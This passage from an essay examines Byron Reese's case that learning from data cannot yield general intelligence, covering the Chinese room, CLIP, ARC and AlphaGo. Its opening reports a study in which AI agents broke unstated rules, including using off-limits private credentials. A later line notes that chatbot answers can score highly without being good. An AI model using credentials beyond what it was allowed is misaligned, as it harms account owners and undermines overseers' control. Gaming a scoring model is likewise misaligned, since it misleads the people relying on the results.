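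The researchers then estimated how the agents would have done if their questions had been answered. Wherever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with its average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have prevented much of the unfinished work but few of the broken rules, because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no particular reason to ask about it.

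The rule-breaking figure is somewhat unfair to the models, because they were scored on rules nobody had given them. A person would have broken some of those rules too. But some tasks had private credentials that were off limits, and most people would hesitate to use someone else's password even without being told not to.

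## Why did Reese think learning from data would not lead to general intelligence?

Reese expected narrow AI to stay narrow mainly because he didn't think finding patterns in data could teach a program to carry over knowledge from one situation to another. People do this when they hesitate to use someone else's password, even on a system they have never seen before. Reese called this ability transfer learning and told Wiltz that it was "the whole ball of wax".

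Reese argued, roughly, that machine learning uses data about the past to make projections about the future, so it is only useful where the future is like the past, and much of life isn't like that. More data and faster computers improve the projections but don't remove the assumption, so he thought they would make narrow AI better without making it general. In his view, an AGI would need something completely different.

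Reese also discussed a separate argument that even a program that gives perfect answers might understand none of them. Experiments can test what a program can do, but they may never settle whether it understands.

### Is the future like the past?

Engineers state the assumption more precisely by saying that the cases a program handles in use should come from the same source as its training examples. A spam filter gets worse when spammers change their wording, because last year's messages no longer represent this year's.

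Reese told Wiltz that "you can't necessarily just ingest everything that's ever been written" and get something that passes the Turing test. OpenAI has since built GPT-4.5, which did pass, in much this way, though it also trained the model on people's judgments of its answers. Reese did qualify his claim with "necessarily", but text from the past got the model much further than he expected.

People also rely on the past, although the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that nobody can prove the future will resemble it. Reese, a futurist, told Squirro that using past patterns to predict the future is "kind of what a futurist is". So the important question is which patterns carry over to new situations, and whether a program can find them.

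### The trout in formaldehyde

Reese asked Wiltz to imagine a trout in a river and an identical trout in a bottle of formaldehyde in a laboratory. Are they the same weight? Yes. The same temperature? No. The same color? Probably not. Reese thought people could answer forty or fifty such questions instantly, even though hardly anyone has handled a trout in formaldehyde. (The obvious answer about weight is slightly wrong, as fish change weight in preserving fluid and biologists have to correct for it.)

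Reese thought learning from data would not lead to general intelligence because there were "too many permutations". He would be right if a program had to learn every case separately. A thousand attributes and a thousand situations make a million combinations for just one kind of fish. But a general rule can cover a huge number of cases. For example, anything that produces no heat ends up at the temperature of its surroundings, whether it is a dead trout or a cup of coffee.

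Language also makes it easier to combine familiar things in new ways, as in "a trout in formaldehyde." Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, calls this compositionality, the ability to put symbols together to express novel concepts. A language model trained on many sentences about trout and many about preserved specimens has material for an answer even if no sentence mentioned both.

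Today's chatbots can answer the trout questions, but because Reese published the example, a careful tester would use a different animal and liquid.

Engineers use "transfer learning" in a narrower sense, to mean training a program on one large task and then training it a little more on a related task with less data. This was already routine in 2018, so Reese's remark that "you can't machine learn your way to transfer learning" is plausible only in his broader sense of the term.

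### The cat without a tail

On This Anthro Life, Reese described how engineers train a program to tell cats from dogs. They give it a million labeled photos of each, and it searches small blocks of pixels for patterns associated with each label. He said a child can recognize a cat after seeing one crayon drawing. If the child later sees a Manx, a tailless breed, the child will call it a kitty without a tail, even though every cat the child had seen before had one.

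Reese called this learning from a sample size of one. But the child has already spent years looking at animals and pictures, so it would be fairer to compare the child with a program that also has broad training.

OpenAI released such a program, CLIP, in 2021, after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Radford and colleagues compared it with an older type of network trained on about 1.3 million labeled photographs. Both named the object correctly in 76 percent of ordinary test photos. When the test moved from photographs to sketches, the reverse of Reese's test, the older network's accuracy fell to 25 percent and CLIP's to 60 percent.

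However, CLIP's training pictures included plenty of drawings, and the child has seen far fewer. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained versions of CLIP on data with one style of picture or the other removed. They found that a significant part of CLIP's success came from having seen pictures in the same style as the test. This is good evidence for Reese's view, because it means some of what looks like generalization is just wider coverage of the past.

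Language models can also learn from very few examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-3 one made-up word used in a sentence. They then gave it a second made-up word, "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". It had only the text of the request to work from, with no further training.

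In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a harder test of this ability, called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-3 solved none. When a more difficult version came out in March 2025, the best models solved only a few percent, but within a year Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85 percent. Developers can practice on similar public puzzles, so these scores partly reflect preparation, but the test puzzles still have their own rules, which the model must infer from a few examples.

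Other experiments show how badly learning can transfer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles, such as moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models did well on puzzles like those in their training but badly when the researchers combined the steps in new ways or changed the length of the text. Training from scratch let the researchers know exactly what was new to the models, which is nearly impossible with a commercial chatbot. But a small model that has seen only letter puzzles also has much less learning to transfer than a chatbot does.

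### Why games suit machines

Reese was fascinated by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and thought one of its moves had to count as creative. But he saw little in it that applied to the real world. Games have a few fixed rules, a board of limited size and clear winners, so two copies of a program can play each other over and over, and every game shows which side did better. He thought writing *Hamilton* or *Harry Potter* was "a whole different thing".

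This is probably the best part of his account, because it also explains much of what came later. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Engineers can have a language model attempt thousands of such problems and reward its successful attempts, much as AlphaGo learned from its wins. On Reese's account, we should expect machines to improve fastest at mathematics and programming.

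AI systems have now solved dozens of mathematical problems that had been open for years or decades. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they can't have been in the training data, and the rules of logic don't determine which ideas to try. Both facts count against defending Reese by saying that mathematics is just another game. The models also do well outside mathematics, so they don't fit Reese's definition of narrow AI.

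Tasks without a clear winner are harder to train for. There is no agreed way to score a musical, for example. Engineers training chatbots often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train another program to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the score. This has made chatbots much more useful, but an answer can get a high score without being good.

### The Chinese room

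None of these results settles whether a machine understands anything. Reese set out the cases for and against AGI in the December 2018 essay. The case against relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

In Reese's version, a man called the Librarian, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a sealed room with thousands of books. Someone slides a question in Chinese under the door. The Librarian looks up the first symbol in book 1, follows the instructions there to look up the next symbol in book 1138, then goes on to book 24,601, and so on. In the final book, he finds instructions for which symbols to copy out as a reply. The person outside finds the answer witty and profound, but the Librarian has no idea what it says. The argument is that computers also just manipulate symbols according to instructions, so they don't understand anything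 either.

One objection is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the Librarian doesn't. Reese replied that the Librarian could memorize all the books and still not know whether he was writing about dishwater or doorbells.

He also presented an opposing argument, which he called "quacks like a duck". If someone can ask the room questions in Chinese and get good answers in Chinese, then the room understands Chinese, whatever is going on inside. Reese attributed this view to Turing.

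Reese didn't choose between the two arguments in the essay. He asked readers whether the room thinks, whether the room or the Librarian understands Chinese, and whether a machine could ever get "the juice", the roboticist Rodney Brooks's term for whatever living things have that robots lack. Reese said that the more often a reader answered yes, the more likely we were to build an AGI.

But this doesn't follow from his own definition of AGI, which is about ability. A machine that could do everything a person can would meet most of that definition even if it understood nothing.

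Reese's room also couldn't exist as he describes it. If a question is 20 characters long and there are 3,000 common characters, the number of possible strings is

3,000²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁹

which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Most of the strings are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible questions to list, so a real room would have to work out its answers. Searle can accept this, since his own version used a set of rules and not a list of answers. It does make the conclusion less obvious, because it's much easier to deny that a list understands Chinese than to deny it of a process that draws inferences.

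The argument still has supporters, including J Mark Bishop, an emeritus professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London. In Pondering AI's *Plain Talk About Talking AI with J Mark Bishop*, he applied it to ChatGPT and concluded that such systems understand nothing, even when their output is astonishing.

### Can a right answer count?

The Chinese room argument limits what the nickel question can show about understanding. If brilliant answers in Chinese don't show that the room understands, then a machine's answer that the sun is bigger than a nickel doesn't show that the machine understands either. The question could then only provide evidence that a machine doesn't understand.

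Evidence can't work like that. Let U mean that a program understands and R that it answers correctly. By the rules of probability,

P(U) = P(U | R) × P(R) + P(U | not R) × P(not R)

The probability we start with is a weighted average of the probabilities we should assign after a right answer and after a wrong one. So if a wrong answer would lower it, a right answer has to raise it.

For example, suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a program understands. Suppose also that it would answer correctly 95 percent of the time if it does and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. A wrong answer should then lower our estimate to about 2 percent, and a right one should raise it to about 32 percent.

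People who are certain that no program can understand anything put the probability that one does at zero. No answer can change that estimate, so even a wrong answer isn't evidence for them. Reese avoided this problem in the 2018 essay by using the nickel question to predict that no machine would pass the Turing test the next year, which is a claim about ability rather than understanding.

### Are people machines?

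Reese told Squirro that the whole debate depends on whether people are machines. He said that if they are, someone will eventually build a mechanical person, and if they aren't, no machine can ever do what a person does.

The second of these inferences is weak because a machine might do what people do without being the same kind of thing, just as airplanes fly without being birds. Reese's essay includes this point in its case for AGI, arguing that even if some magical part of the brain made us intelligent, there might be another way to achieve intelligence.

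In *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity* (2023), an interview with Ross Dawson, Reese said that all but three of his 118 podcast guests disagreed with him about whether AGI was possible. This majority is weak evidence that it is possible, because most of the guests had chosen to work on AI. When Reese asked general audiences for a show of hands, only about 20 percent believed that they themselves were machines. Most guests also doubted that the methods of the day would be enough to reach AGI, so the count does not support those methods.

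The doubters had different reasons. The investor Esther Dyson said that machines don't have souls, and another guest thought a single neuron might be more complicated than a supercomputer.

Reese explained his doubts to This Anthro Life by saying that nobody knows how the brain works, how it gives rise to a mind, or how anything comes to be conscious. He liked to cite a worm with only 302 neurons. He said that a project called OpenWorm had spent 20 years trying to reproduce its behavior on a computer and still didn't know if this was possible. OpenWorm began in 2011, but his point that the worm is surprisingly hard to model is fair.

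Reese told Wiltz that people would therefore not be able to engineer an AGI and would have to evolve it, if it was possible at all. But people have often built things before they understood them. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers got working before physicists had developed the theory of heat. He acknowledged that understanding brains better would be very helpful.

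Modern AI is also less engineered than Reese's contrast suggests. A language model's rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time to reduce the model's errors, and its developers often can't say what a particular number does. This process has more in common with evolution than with designing a mind piece by piece, although nothing reproduces and people choose the goal.

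Reese's later work makes his answer to the Chinese room harder to defend. His book *We Are Agora* argues that people together form a living superorganism, as bees form a hive. He told Dawson that a hive keeps itself at 97 degrees Fahrenheit, which no bee can do, and that a person has a sense of humor although none of their cells does. By the same reasoning, a room might understand Chinese although the Librarian inside it doesn't. Reese could reply that such abilities emerge only from living parts. He told Dawson that people have something emergent that we can't reproduce in a "fab" (a chip factory), but he called this an intuition and said he could be wrong.

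### Reese on ChatGPT

In an article published on the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Reese and Hurt (2023) placed language models in a four-billion-year history of storing information, after DNA, brains, writing, printing and the internet. They saw these models as an attempt to combine all human knowledge into a single source. Someone who asked how a cold differs from the flu would get one answer based on millions of web pages, though Reese and Hurt wrote that working out which pages were accurate was "not yet the reality".

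Two weeks later, Reese told Dawson that he loved AI and thought this was "huge", but that nobody should ask a language model to drive their car or tell them whom to marry. He still didn't believe general intelligence was possible. In This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024), he worried that giving language models names encourages people to think of them as alive, when each is "just a fancy database". He doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about language models since.

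Because a language model composes answers instead of retrieving them, it can invent a book that doesn't exist, and it can also solve a problem that nobody has solved before. Alexa's old knowledge base could do neither, so "database" is a poor description of a language model.

### The best defense of Reese today

A stronger argument for Reese's position came from a speaker at the World Science Festival, who credited most of the recent progress to the "harness" rather than to scaling, which means using more data and computing power. The harness is the ordinary software around a language model, including loops, conditional statements and tools for running Python code. These are methods from classical AI, in which people write the rules. If the speaker is right, learning from data did need help from something different, as Reese had predicted.

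The best reply is that the harness is old technology. Programmers already had loops, conditional statements and Python in 2018, but none of these could interpret an ordinary request. The new part is a trained model that can decide when to run a program, write it, and fix it when it fails.

Some of the progress also came from rewarding models for solving problems. Models trained this way learn from their own new attempts as well as from what people have already written. Reese described machine learning as a study of data about the past, which leaves this out, even though he had seen AlphaGo learn that way.
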